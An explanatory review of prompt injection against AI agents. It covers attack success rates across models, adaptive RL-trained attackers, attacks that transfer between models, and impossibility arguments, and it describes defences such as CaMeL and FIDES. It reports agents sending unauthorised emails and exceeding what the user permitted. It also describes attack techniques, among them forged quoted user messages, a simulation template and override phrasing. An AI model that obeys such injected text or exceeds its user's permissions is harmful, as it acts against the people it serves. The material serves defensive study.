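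The differences between models are evidence that training matters. A model's score on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, only weakly predicted its resistance, and with 13 models the correlation could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability. But training specifically against injection was not enough by itself. Meta's SecAlign-70B, which comes from the same line of work as the preference training above, was among the open-weight models tested. These models, whose parameters anyone can download, were generally easier to mislead than the Claude and GPT models.

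Participants successfully attacked every model, including Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For each model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

Gray Swan then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on other models rarely worked on Opus 4.5, and none of those from the much weaker Qwen3 VL did. One template, which presents the task as a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

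These transfer rates may be somewhat too high, because participants often adapted an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. They still suggest that an attacker doesn't need to know which model an agent uses, and that the most resistant model is the most useful one to practise on if the attacker can make the extra attempts.

### Results for newer Claude models

Anthropic's published injection results for its new models vary greatly with the setting. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment all failed in tests from February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

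Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) compares that model with Opus 4.8. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had trained on the test scenarios. The browser test used attacks by professional testers. In the table, percentages are the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the numbers in brackets are scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The models reasoned before answering in all tests.

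| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | 7.03% (23) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 | 7.14% (7) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | 10 | 31.5% (81) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

The safeguards in the first two rows are probes, which inspect each tool result for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. The safeguard in the browser row is "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The Decoder reported an attack success rate of zero against browser agents running on Opus 5, but this holds only with auto mode on.

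Without safeguards, attackers succeeded eight to thirteen times less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8. In computer use, the success rate for a single attempt fell from 17.8% in February to about 0.5% in July, although the tests may have changed in between.

More capable models were not reliably more resistant to injected instructions. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, had the best result so far on an external Gray Swan benchmark. But in July's browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 scenarios, compared with only nine for the smaller Sonnet 5.

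Another test reuses attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 0.5% of the time with one attempt and 5.5% with 15. The figures for Opus 5 were 0.2% and 2.0%. Among other developers' models, Meta's Muse Spark was the most resistant, with a 16.5% attack success rate after 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models were tested without extra safeguards, which the other models may have had.

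By September the benchmark also included attacks from a later round of competitions, bringing it to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an attack success rate of 0.1% for that model after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. But the rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% on the earlier version of the benchmark to 4.8%. The model hadn't changed, so most of the rise probably comes from the new attacks and scenarios.

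The coding results changed even more. Shade's success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% to 2.68% of attempts, and the number of scenarios in which it succeeded rose from 13 to 27. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, or 2.05% with probes. In the September tests, an older model, Opus 4.8, took over whenever a filter against misuse in hacking or biology blocked a request. This may explain much of the change. Shade succeeded in 9.70% of attempts against Fable 5 under this arrangement, compared with 0.45% in July against Mythos 5, the same model with looser restrictions. Shade had trained against earlier Claude models, so it may have done better whenever Opus 4.8 took over. However, Anthropic found no such effect on the Gray Swan benchmark, where Fable 5.1 and its substitute were about equally resistant.

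If this explanation is right, a safeguard against one kind of misuse made the product easier to attack in another way. Either way, the higher figure matters more to users because they use the whole system, not just the model.

### Attackers that adapt to the defence

Anthropic warns that a model may do well against known attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones. The best-known demonstration is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get a model to break its own rules. Several of the defences were training methods, including a later version of SecAlign. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero for attackers. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers, and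 got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

A defender of training could reply that these were mostly academic projects on small models, and that a large developer with its own automated attacker would do better. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September on commercial models from several developers. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write injections. This attacker could query the target model but could not see its parameters.

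Such an attacker has trouble getting started. For each task it writes a group of $K$ injections, and it learns by comparing those that worked with those that didn't. If each one works with probability $s$, the chance that the group contains both kinds is

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

If each injection has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 89%. If each has a 0.01% chance, that figure falls to about 0.1%, and the attacker learns almost nothing. When Yin and colleagues trained their attacker directly against GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra, two of OpenAI's 2026 models, it never succeeded.

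They therefore started with an easier target, GPT-5-nano, then moved on to Luna and then to Terra. It was important that the attacker could already win occasionally against the next model before moving on to it. When they started with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano, the attacker's later success rate against Luna within ten attempts was 1.4% instead of 87.5%. The attacker was the same small model with the same learning method in both cases, so Luna's apparent robustness depended heavily on which model the attacker had practised on first.

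The final attacker had these results on AgentDyn, a set of 560 test cases in which agents shop, work with code on GitHub or handle everyday tasks:

| Target | Did the attacker train on it? | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Yes | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Yes | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna | No | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | No | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | No | 7.7% | 22.3% |
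| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | No | 49.0% | 87.1% |

A standard fixed attack scored zero on five of the six models that the attacker had not trained on, and 3.6% on the sixth. SecOPD is a training method designed to make models resist adaptive attackers, so its result is a bad sign for training as a defence. The SecOPD model had learned to resist a fixed attack and, presumably, the adaptive attacks its developers had tried, but not this attacker's.

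Yin and colleagues then trained the attacker further against Muse Spark 1.2, and the attacker's success rate on a single attempt rose from 14.2% to 61.9%. Meanwhile, Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 and reported that it resisted injection better. Without further training, the attacker succeeded against the new version 45.4% of the time. An update that stops earlier attacks may therefore help little against an attacker that has learned a more general skill.

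The study has limits. It includes no Claude models, and Luna and Terra are easier to mislead than Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model. The attacker did best on the GitHub cases, which it had trained on. Against GPT-6-Luna, a single attempt succeeded 48.2% of the time on GitHub tasks and only 2.4% on shopping tasks. Training an attacker this way takes many queries to a commercial model, and the model's developer might notice them.

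Defenders can use the same technique. Yin and colleagues suggest training models against their attacker, and OpenAI already has GPT-Red, an internal attacker that improves by self-play. It is unclear which side gains more from better automated attackers. The defender can train against far more attacks than any one criminal can write. But the defender has to leave a released model in use for weeks or months, which gives attackers a fixed target to practise on.

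### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker who fails can try again. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent of one another, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

On the July benchmark, a single attack attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 3.0% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and an 86% chance in 1,000. By this reasoning, even a very resistant model only delays an attacker who keeps trying.

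But Anthropic measured 2.0% after 15 attempts, not 3.0%. Rounding can't explain the difference, since even a rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. The attempts were not independent, because those on the same scenario share a user request, tools and a goal. If the model handles that combination well, most of them will fail.

In July's computer-use test, for example, Opus 5's rate of 0.54% means about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario. About 7.5% of the attempts in that scenario succeeded. None succeeded in the other 13 scenarios, which had 200 attempts each.

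A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose attempts succeed 5% of the time in one scenario out of every 25, and never in the rest. The average is again 0.2%. After 15 attempts, the attacker has succeeded in 2.1% of scenarios, close to the figure for Opus 5. After 1,000 attempts the share is 4%, not 86%, and it never goes higher. More generally, if the success probability $P$ varies between scenarios, then

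$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-P)^n\right]\le 1-\left(1-\mathbb{E}[P]\right)^n$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over scenarios. Putting the average rate into the simple formula therefore gives too high a figure whenever scenarios differ. The effect is also large in the results of Yin and colleagues. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, ten independent attempts at 18.3% each would succeed in 87% of cases, while the attacker actually succeeded in 45.0%.

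This is good for most users. But if someone's agent does the kind of task on which the model is weak, the average rate greatly understates their risk, and they usually have no way to know.

The formula can also understate an attacker's strength, because it assumes that the attacker doesn't learn from failed attempts. Before training, Qwen3-4B succeeded against Muse Spark 1.2 in 0.1% of attempts. At that rate, it would need about 1,000 attempts per success, but after training it needed fewer than two.

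### One good attack, many inboxes

A success rate averages over good and bad attacks, but an attacker can test attacks privately and send only the ones that work. In the competition, people needed about 200 attempts on average for each success against Opus 4.5, a success rate of 0.5%. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks on the model they had originally beaten, at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT models. So someone who practises on their own copy of an agent, as Zenity's researchers did, may find a message after about 200 attempts that works about half the time against other agents in a similar situation. The 0.5% mainly measures how much work the attacker had to do beforehand, not the risk to the people who receive that message.

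The same problem affects estimates of total harm. Suppose attackers send hostile emails to batches of 1,000 agents, all running on the same model, and 0.2% of the attacks succeed, for an average of two victims per batch. If the outcomes were independent, most batches would produce between zero and five victims. But if every agent in a batch gets the same email, most batches may produce no victims, while an occasional batch produces hundreds. A company that has seen no successful attacks for a year could be in either situation.

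Attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios against Opus 5 in auto mode, but this result can't rule out that around 2% of scenarios are vulnerable. If 2.3% were vulnerable, a test of 129 randomly chosen scenarios would still find none about 5% of the time. That calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test. Anthropic's testers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, an earlier model, and someone who practised against Opus 5 in auto mode might find attacks that work.

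A low attack success rate is also impressive only if the agent still does its ordinary work well, since an agent that ignored every email would never follow an instruction injected through one.

With those conditions, the fall in success rates is real progress. Someone who sends the same crude injection to millions of people will get little from a model like Opus 5 or Fable 5.1, and may go after easier targets. The low rate offers less protection to an agent that can make payments from a company's bank account, because an attacker who wants that money can try 200 times, or 20,000, and needs to succeed only once.

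## Arguments that prompt injection cannot be eliminated

Training has made injection attacks succeed much less often, but this decline can't show whether their success rate will ever reach zero. Some researchers and companies argue that it won't. The UK's NCSC sees a "good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak* quotes that warning and a similar one from OpenAI. Arguments for such predictions are based on how language models process text, what an agent can know about the messages it receives, or the history of online scams.

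### From a missing boundary to a permanent flaw

A common argument goes roughly like this:

1. A language model has no built-in mechanism that keeps instructions apart from data.
2. It therefore has to learn the difference from a finite number of training examples.
3. An attacker can word a hostile message in endlessly many ways, including ways that no example covered.
4. So training can't guarantee that the model will treat every hostile message as data.
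5. Prompt injection is therefore permanent.

The first premise is consistent with the role-marker experiments of Ye and colleagues and seems to hold for widely used models, though AI companies don't publish the full designs of their strongest models. The fourth step is also reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A model without a guarantee may still behave correctly, and somebody might build a model for which the first premise is false.

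Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the argument into a theorem. They define a property they call semantic-faithful control. Let $s$ be the trusted instructions, and let $u$ and $u'$ be two outside texts with the same meaning, such as a sentence in plain English and the same sentence in an encoding. Let $C$ stand for the model's decisions about refusing, calling tools and writing to memory. The model has the property if, for all such texts,

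$$C(s,u)=C(s,u')$$

The theorem is that no mechanism inside an ordinary model can guarantee this. The proof first notes that outside text enters the same calculation that produces the model's decisions. Next, the model can't perfectly recover from its internal representations who wrote a piece of text. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

$$\tfrac12\,(1-\mathrm{TV})$$

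Here TV is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0, when the representations of trusted and untrusted text have the same distribution, to 1, when their distributions don't overlap. Finally, developers can train a model on only finitely many wordings, so its behaviour on all the others remains uncertain.

The proof breaks down at its last step, where it moves from the absence of a guarantee on a new wording to failure on that wording. A pupil who has answered a hundred sums correctly may have learned to add or may have memorised the answers. The hundred sums can't show which, but a pupil who has learned to add will get the next one right. A trained model might likewise handle every wording correctly even though nobody could prove it from the training examples. (Rice's theorem leaves a similar gap, since it rules out a universal checker but not a safe program.)

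The overlap between representations in the model's deeper layers is also only an assumption. Pant and colleagues support it with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, but the distance they measured can be small even between two groups that never overlap.

Even if the proof were repaired, it would concern the wrong property. An agent that forwards the user's invoices whenever an email asks, however the request is worded or encoded, has semantic-faithful control because its decisions depend only on meaning. An agent that refuses a hostile request in English but checks with the user when the same request is encoded lacks this property, although it does no harm in either case.

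The theorem also has a limited scope. Pant and colleagues exclude models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, models whose internal connections keep untrusted text away from the relevant calculations, and systems in which outside software authorises tool calls. The argument therefore covers the design that is usual today, and whether prompt injection can be eliminated in other designs is a question for experiments.

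### Models with a boundary built in

An ordinary model turns a token (a word or part of one) into the same list of numbers, called an embedding, whether it comes from the developer or a stranger. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes this by rotating the embedding of every token that counts as data by 90 degrees. The surrounding program decides which tokens are data, so an attacker can't undo the rotation by changing what they write.

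With ASIDE, a probe could distinguish instructions from data with 100% accuracy from the model's first layer, but models still sometimes obeyed text marked as data. Averaged over six small open models, ASIDE cut the attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another, without any training on attacks. Pant and colleagues name ASIDE as an example of the separation their theorem calls for, so these results suggest that such separation isn't enough by itself.

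Two later designs intervene in attention, the mechanism that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) attaches a source label to every token and trains a penalty on attention from the model's own output to outside text. Attacks unlike those in training succeeded at most 0.05% of the time on four small models. Attackers with full access to one of them, Llama 3 8B, succeeded 1.44% of the time with one method and 1.56% with another, compared with about 50% against the unprotected model. Switching off the penalty raised the success rate of ordinary attacks to between 68% and 90%, so most of the protection came from the penalty. However, the tests involved tasks such as classifying text and solving maths problems, which are easier to protect than an agent with access to a mailbox.

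Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, give each of the model's attention heads, the units that calculate attention, its own adjustable gates. If a head would normally give token $j$ a weight proportional to $e^{a_j}$, the gate changes this to

$$\sigma(g)\,e^{a_j}$$

where $\sigma(g)$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on whether the token comes from a trusted source. Training can nearly close the gate in heads that follow instructions and leave it open in heads that only read. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in up to 97% of cases against the open model GPT-OSS-20B, 85% against a version with SecAlign training, and 10% against the version with gates. An attacker with full access to the model still reached 50%, but needed about three times as much computing power.

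These results are promising for such a young line of work. They all come from models much weaker than the leading ones, and they don't show how low the rate can go. Shilov and colleagues also restrict their claim to cases where outside text should serve only as data, as when an agent summarises a web page. The claim doesn't cover the agent that answers urgent email, because that agent is supposed to do some of what strangers ask.

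### Contextual integrity

Suppose an email asks a company's agent to pay a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The dangerous part is the claim of approval, which is a factual claim rather than an instruction. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still have to decide whether to believe it. If the model ignored every such claim, it would also refuse refunds that the department head really had approved.

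Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, analyse such cases with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. According to the theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting as well as on the information. A doctor may send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Five parameters describe such a norm, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend them from disclosures to everything an agent does:

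| Parameter | Question about the agent's action | In the refund request |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who really made the request? | The employee named in the email, or an impostor |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The owner of the bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The company, whose money it is |
| Information type | What data or action does the request involve? | A payment |
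| Transmission principle | Under what authority may the agent act? | The department head's approval |

An attack then gives the agent a false value for one of the parameters, one that would make the action right if it were true. Text that imitates a system message falsifies the sender, and the old trick of telling a model to ignore its previous instructions falsifies the authority. An agent that gets all five parameters right must still judge whether the action is legitimate, and an attacker can manipulate that judgment too, for example by writing that an important client will leave unless someone confirms a meeting today.

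### Two situations that look the same

The impossibility argument that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build on this has four premises:

1. Whether an action is right depends on facts about the world, such as whether the department head approved the refund.
2. The agent can verify some of these facts but not others.
3. In some cases, an attacker can produce exactly what the agent would observe if the action were right.
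4. The agent's decision can depend only on what it observes.

Take two situations that fit the third premise. In the good one, the approval is real, and in the bad one an attacker forged it. The emails, the agent's memory and the results of every check it can make are identical. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent pays when it observes all this. By the fourth premise, $q$ is the same in both situations. In the bad one, the agent makes a mistake if it pays, which has probability $q$. In the good one, it makes a mistake if it refuses, which has probability $1-q$. The two error rates therefore add up to

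$$q+(1-q)=1$$

At least one of them must be 50% or more. An agent that never pays a forged refund never pays the matching real one either. Better training can change $q$, but neither training nor more intelligence can change the sum.

This proof is valid, and it is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the third premise. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment. They predict that the ambiguity will become more common as agents become more autonomous.

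The premise also requires the two situations to look exactly alike to the agent. If the agent can partly distinguish forged approvals from real ones, the lowest possible sum of the error rates is $1-\mathrm{TV}$, where TV is now the distance between what the agent observes in the two situations. With a distance of 0.9, the sum could be as low as 0.1, though a good attacker tries to reduce that distance.

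### A thousand refund requests

The theorem treats the two errors alike, but a company would not. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1 approval in 1,000 is forged, that paying a forged one costs the company 20,000, and that refusing a real one costs 50 in complaints and staff time. If the agent can't tell them apart and pays with probability $q$, the expected loss per request is

$$0.001\times 20{,}000\times q+0.999\times 50\times(1-q)=20q+49.95(1-q)$$

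Always paying costs 20 per request on average, and always refusing costs 49.95. Paying only some of the time costs an amount in between, so the best policy is to always pay. That is a sensible choice for a company, but it doesn't eliminate prompt injection, because it lets every forged approval through.

That decision depends on the share of approvals that are forged. If it exceeds about 1 in 400, refusing becomes cheaper than paying. Attackers who notice that the agent always pays have a strong incentive to push the share above that level, and the company then has to refuse honest employees or find out more about each request.

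The problem changes if the agent can get more information. Suppose department heads record their approvals in a database that nobody else can write to, and the agent looks up each refund there. The good and bad situations now look different to the agent, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. If the lookup never errs and costs 5 per request, it is cheaper than always paying. If each check instead requires a phone call that costs 30, always paying is still cheaper at the original rate of forgery, even though the company could catch the fraud by calling.

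Verification also makes the agent depend on the sources it checks. An attacker can steal a department head's password and create a false entry in the database, or lie to the department head to get a refund approved. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that attackers can invent an open-ended range of contexts, while each check covers only some of them. This is plausible for a general assistant but less convincing for an agent with one narrow job, where a company may be able to list and check every fact that matters.

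Some actions are never wanted, so an agent can always refuse them without blocking legitimate work. For example, if the user never wants the agent to send money, it can refuse every payment request. A system can also avoid having to choose between obeying and refusing by removing the agent's ability to act. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, for agents with a fixed plan, withdrawing tools before the first untrusted text arrives stops prompt injection from causing leaks. However, the agent can no longer do any task that needs those tools afterwards.

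The theorem is about deception in general and doesn't depend on anything specific to language models, so a human clerk with the same email and the same database would face the same two error rates. A forged approval counts as prompt injection if it leads the model to act against its user, so the result bears on whether anyone can eliminate prompt injection entirely. But it gives no reason to think that an agent must obey an email telling it to resign on the user's behalf when the user only wanted an out-of-office reply.

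### What the experiments measured

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how current defences and models handle false claims. For the first experiment, they generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that were identical except for one clause. In one email, the clause claimed that the user's assistant already had permission to reply, for instance under a company policy. In the other, it said only that an automated reply would be fine.

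Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for detecting injections, scored 0.43 and 0.59 on the emails. The score is the chance that the classifier rates a random email with a false claim as more suspicious than a random one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers saw only the email and not what the user had permitted, so even a very good one would have had little basis for judging the claims. The result is best read as evidence that a filter on incoming text can't detect these false claims.

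In the next test, an email agent received the same messages along with a user's request that only allowed reading, such as a request for a summary. The agent should not have sent any replies. Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission and 49.8% of the neutral ones. SecAlign-70B, the same model with extra training against injection, replied to 88.2% and 85.1%, respectively. When the user permitted replies, both models sent them more than 97% of the time.

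SecAlign, the model trained to resist injections, took unauthorised actions more often than the original. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training suppressed responses to typical injection phrases, or was designed for a simpler setting in which no outside action was ever appropriate. The false claims themselves made a difference of only three or four percentage points. Most failures in both models came from exceeding the limits of the user's request rather than from believing the false claims. In a further test on 4,300 human-written injections, neither model sent anything, but when asked to flag suspicious content, SecAlign reported only 54.6% of the attacks, compared with 89.8% for the original.

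In an automated attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, another copy of the model wrote the emails, and a judge reported after each attempt how the agent had interpreted the claim of permission. The attacker had three independent runs of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. It got the agent to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of the scenarios, whereas the original emails from the paired set had worked in 0.67%. The attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases.

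In one scenario, the user had asked the agent to summarize emails about staff training. The attacker's original email said that a colleague in compliance had cleared the agent to confirm attendance, but the agent pointed out that the user had given no such permission. The attacker then put a forged message from the user below its own, as though quoting an earlier exchange, and the agent offered to send the confirmation. A vaguer forgery about automating "standard HR stuff" worked less well because the agent noticed that a compliance record was more formal than that. The agent sent the confirmation when the final version had the user mention training confirmations specifically and added that other departments had already replied.

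The best emails also worked unchanged on other models. They succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. A forged quotation from the user apparently exploits something these models have in common. Their developers have since released stronger models, which these figures don't cover.

The experiment measured how easily a forged quotation misled these models when they had no way to check it. It did not demonstrate the kind of failure that the theorem makes unavoidable. An agent could search the user's sent mail for the quoted message, but the agent in the test had only a tool for sending. Its instructions also required it to send email without asking the user first when sending was appropriate, which ruled out the easiest check. The emails it sent were mostly routine confirmations, and a model might be more careful with a payment.

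When the attacker was not allowed to forge anything and could only argue that a reply would serve the user, it rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 79.0% of scenarios, though the attacker sometimes broke the rule by inventing permission.

Two further experiments suggest that many errors are avoidable. In 300 conversations, a user let another person direct the agent within certain limits, and that person later asked for something outside them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 29.9% of cases when it had seen no earlier requests, and in 7.0% after it had seen some legitimate ones. The rate fell from 36.2% to 24.5% for GPT-5.4 and from 32.2% to 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. All three still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests. With more context, the models complied with fewer forbidden requests without refusing noticeably more permitted ones, so they had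 not been at the limit that the theorem describes.

The other experiment used 100 email threads in which a colleague made one permitted request and one that required writing to someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added one clear sentence saying that external messages needed their approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models stopped writing to outsiders altogether.

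### The comparison with scams

OpenAI predicts that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved because it resembles "scams and social engineering on the web". Social engineering means manipulating people into giving access or information. The argument is that prompt injection works like a scam and nobody has managed to eliminate scams, so nobody will eliminate prompt injection either. An argument by analogy can make its conclusion likely at best, and how likely depends on how similar prompt injection is to scams.

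OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives more reason to think they are similar. Early injections could be plain commands to AI agents, added to a Wikipedia page. As models learned to ignore these, attackers began to write messages that would look normal in an office. In 2025, outside researchers reported one disguised as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It claimed that the reader's assistant had full authority to submit an employee's details to a compliance system, and it worked in 50% of tests that used a particular user request. OpenAI argues that recognising such a message is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

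Comparing prompt injection to scams is misleading, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as trust, inattention and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a flaw in the architecture of language models. People can learn to spot scams, but only OpenAI can repair its models. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least makes it seem acceptable that agents can be tricked because people can.

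The Decoder is right about some attacks. Ye and colleagues put forged reasoning in messages to models. The models often treated it as their own and accepted even absurd justifications, such as that a forbidden request was fine because the user was wearing a green shirt. Scam victims don't mistake a stranger's letter for their own thoughts, so if a better architecture removes this confusion, the history of scams will have been a poor guide to this part of the problem.

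The objection is weaker for the forged refund approval, which could also deceive a careful person and which no change of architecture would expose. Models can also learn from experience, and retraining a model improves it for every user at once. Human victims don't all learn at once, which is a reason to be less pessimistic than OpenAI. But attackers can practise on a copy of the agent, which supports OpenAI's pessimism.

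The complaint about responsibility has some basis. OpenAI advises users to limit the accounts an agent can reach, to check its requests for confirmation and to avoid broad instructions. But OpenAI also builds protections that don't depend on users noticing an attack. It gives the example of an employer who expects some customers to lie, and so uses separate software to limit the refunds a customer service worker can give. Even if OpenAI's prediction is convenient for the company, it could still be correct.

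Whether prompt injection can be solved also depends partly on what "solved" means. OpenAI says its goal is an agent that people can trust like "a highly competent, security-aware colleague". Such a colleague may still fall for an excellent forgery once in a career. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person does. This is compatible with the theorem about refunds, because even the best possible reasoner can't tell apart two situations that look identical. If OpenAI is right, the human record of falling for scams overstates how often future agents will fall for them.

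## Agent designs that rule out some injection attacks

The code around a model can make some injections harmless even if the model treats everything it reads as trustworthy. In a design that security researchers call plan-then-execute, the agent chooses its actions from the user's request alone, before it opens any email or web page. Similarly, a parameterised query fixes the database command before it receives user input.

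Suppose a user asks an agent to read the latest email from Anna and send her a polite reply. The plan is to fetch the email, draft a reply and send it to Anna. If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's invoices to a stranger, the model may treat it as a genuine request, but the plan has no forwarding step and the code that carries out the plan doesn't add one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests this design for email assistants and says it shouldn't make them much less useful in most cases, because they shouldn't take new instructions from incoming mail anyway.

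The attacker can still influence the text of the reply. If Anna's account has been compromised, a hidden instruction could make the model put private data into its answer, which the agent would then send as planned.

### CaMeL

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. A privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL on this idea in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adding labels that record where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the kind of plan CaMeL runs. A user wants to tell Bob that a meeting is at three, and Bob's address is somewhere in the messages of a group chat.

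The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant(f"Extract Bob's email from: {messages}", EmailAddress)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the messages and stores them in a variable, with one label for their source and another for who may read them. The privileged model never sees their text.
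2. It passes the messages to the quarantined model and accepts only an email address in return. If someone has posted a hostile instruction in the chat, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. That is all it can do, because its answer goes into a variable and never reaches the privileged model.
3. Before sending, it runs a policy, a small function that a developer has written for this tool. The policy inspects the labels on the address and the message, then allows or denies the call. If it requires a trusted recipient, it denies this one, because the address came from messages that other people wrote.

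The fixed program stops an injection from adding actions, and the labels limit what an attacker can do with false data. But the policy in this example would deny the call even if the address really were Bob's, because the label shows only where the address came from, so the user would have to supply it. Other policies block legitimate requests less often. One lets the agent change a bank password only if the new password came from the user, as it normally does when the request is genuine.

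Much of the evidence on such designs comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed only 49 of the 97 tasks, even with no attacks. The policies blocked a harmless request in at least 17 of the 48 failed tasks, and the plan didn't do what the user wanted in 22 more. A better planning model might fix the planning failures.

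CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the whole program before any of it runs. This allows rules about the order of events, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every incident ticket it opens. Such rules are hard to express in a policy that looks at one call at a time. If a plan breaks a rule, the planner receives the offending sequence of steps and tries again. In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one, but its developers had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express.

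### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible design from Microsoft. Its planner chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. When a tool returns untrusted text, the framework shows the planner only the name of a variable that contains it. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it. Opening it marks the planner's whole context as untrusted, and the policies then block any consequential action.

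Labels carry over to whatever the agent derives from the data. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ may read one document and $B$, $C$ and $D$ may read another, the people who may read a summary of both are

$$\{A,B,C\}\cap\{B,C,D\}=\{B,C\}$$

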